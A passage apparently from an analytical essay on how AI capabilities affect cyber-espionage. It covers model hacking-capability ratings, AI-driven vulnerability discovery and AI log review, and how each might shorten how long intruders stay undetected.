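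That conclusion may already be out of date, because the models have improved since. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a system card in which OpenAI judges that both of these models, its newest, have crossed the "Critical" line for hacking ability in its safety rules. The rating covers only what the models can do, so it doesn't show that spies are using them or that their intrusions now last longer.

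Defenders have the same technology. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that disclosures of software flaws spiked after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale. In a test of rediscovering known flaws, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, according to Webtekno, so the share missed fell by about half. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 to scan their own code, and security organisations can apply for direct access to the model.

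Fixing more flaws makes it harder for intruders to get into a network, or to return after being evicted. It does much less against an intruder who is already inside and using valid passwords. Disclosing a flaw also reveals it to attackers, so companies that are slow to install the fix may be in more danger for a while.

AI that reads logs could have the largest effect on dwell time, because it can examine every record each day, which people can't. In the search formula, a daily review with a 2% chance of finding the intruder gives an expected stay of about 50 days, compared with 105 days for a quarterly search with a 60% chance. This assumes that each review's chance of success is independent of earlier reviews, but activity that looks normal to the AI one day may look just as normal the next.

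AI will probably shorten spies' stays most on well-recorded systems and least on unmonitored devices, where it has no logs to read. The median dwell time for espionage could then fall without the longest stays getting shorter. No published figures test this yet, since Mandiant's latest edition covers investigations only up to December 2025.
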